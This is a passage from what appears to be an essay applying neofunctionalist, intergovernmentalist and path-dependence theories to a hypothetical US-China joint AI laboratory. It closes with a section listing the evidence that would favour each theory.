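A neofunctionalist could argue that AI is a better starting point than coal, steel or atomic energy because it affects every sector. If hospitals, banks, schools and ministries in both countries relied on one model, a decision about its behaviour would in effect be a common policy on health, finance and education. Leaving the project would become as frightening as leaving the euro. Shared danger would also make separate development less attractive to both governments, and AI could help them run common institutions by checking data centres or drafting rules that both sides could accept. On this view, the pressures towards union could build up in four years, rather than the forty they took in Europe.

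These pressures could produce common inspection, but political union is much less likely. Goldstein and Salib's design gives each country its own version of the model so that they do not have to agree on values. The more sectors AI affects, the more each government has to lose by letting a rival help decide how it works, as Hoffmann would have expected. The two governments can also respond to a shared danger by restricting AI or making their own systems safer, neither of which requires a shared laboratory. Speed is a further problem for the neofunctionalist account, because if AI can change the balance of power within months, each government will worry more about what the other might do during the merger.

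### What to watch for

The two governments can provide some useful evidence about these theories without founding a joint laboratory. If they use the incident channel in a real emergency and then agree to inspect the systems that caused it, one limited form of cooperation will have created a need for another, as neofunctionalists expect. If the United States instead relaxes its chip export controls in return for Chinese inspections, Moravcsik's model of bargaining will fit better. If the two countries keep exchanging views but each writes its own safety rules, that would support Sheehan's expectation.

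If the two governments found a laboratory, intergovernmentalists would expect the original agreement to set detailed inspection rules and shares that favour the country with the better alternatives. Neofunctionalists would have a stronger case if the governments first rejected inspections of private data centres and accepted them later only because the laboratory could not work otherwise. If a new American president had campaigned against the laboratory but kept it because American companies depended on it, that would be evidence for Pierson. The clearest sign of a control gap would be if the laboratory's director refused an order from one sponsor and the work continued. Hoffmann's supporters could point to separate military models, especially if both governments kept building them while sharing everything else.
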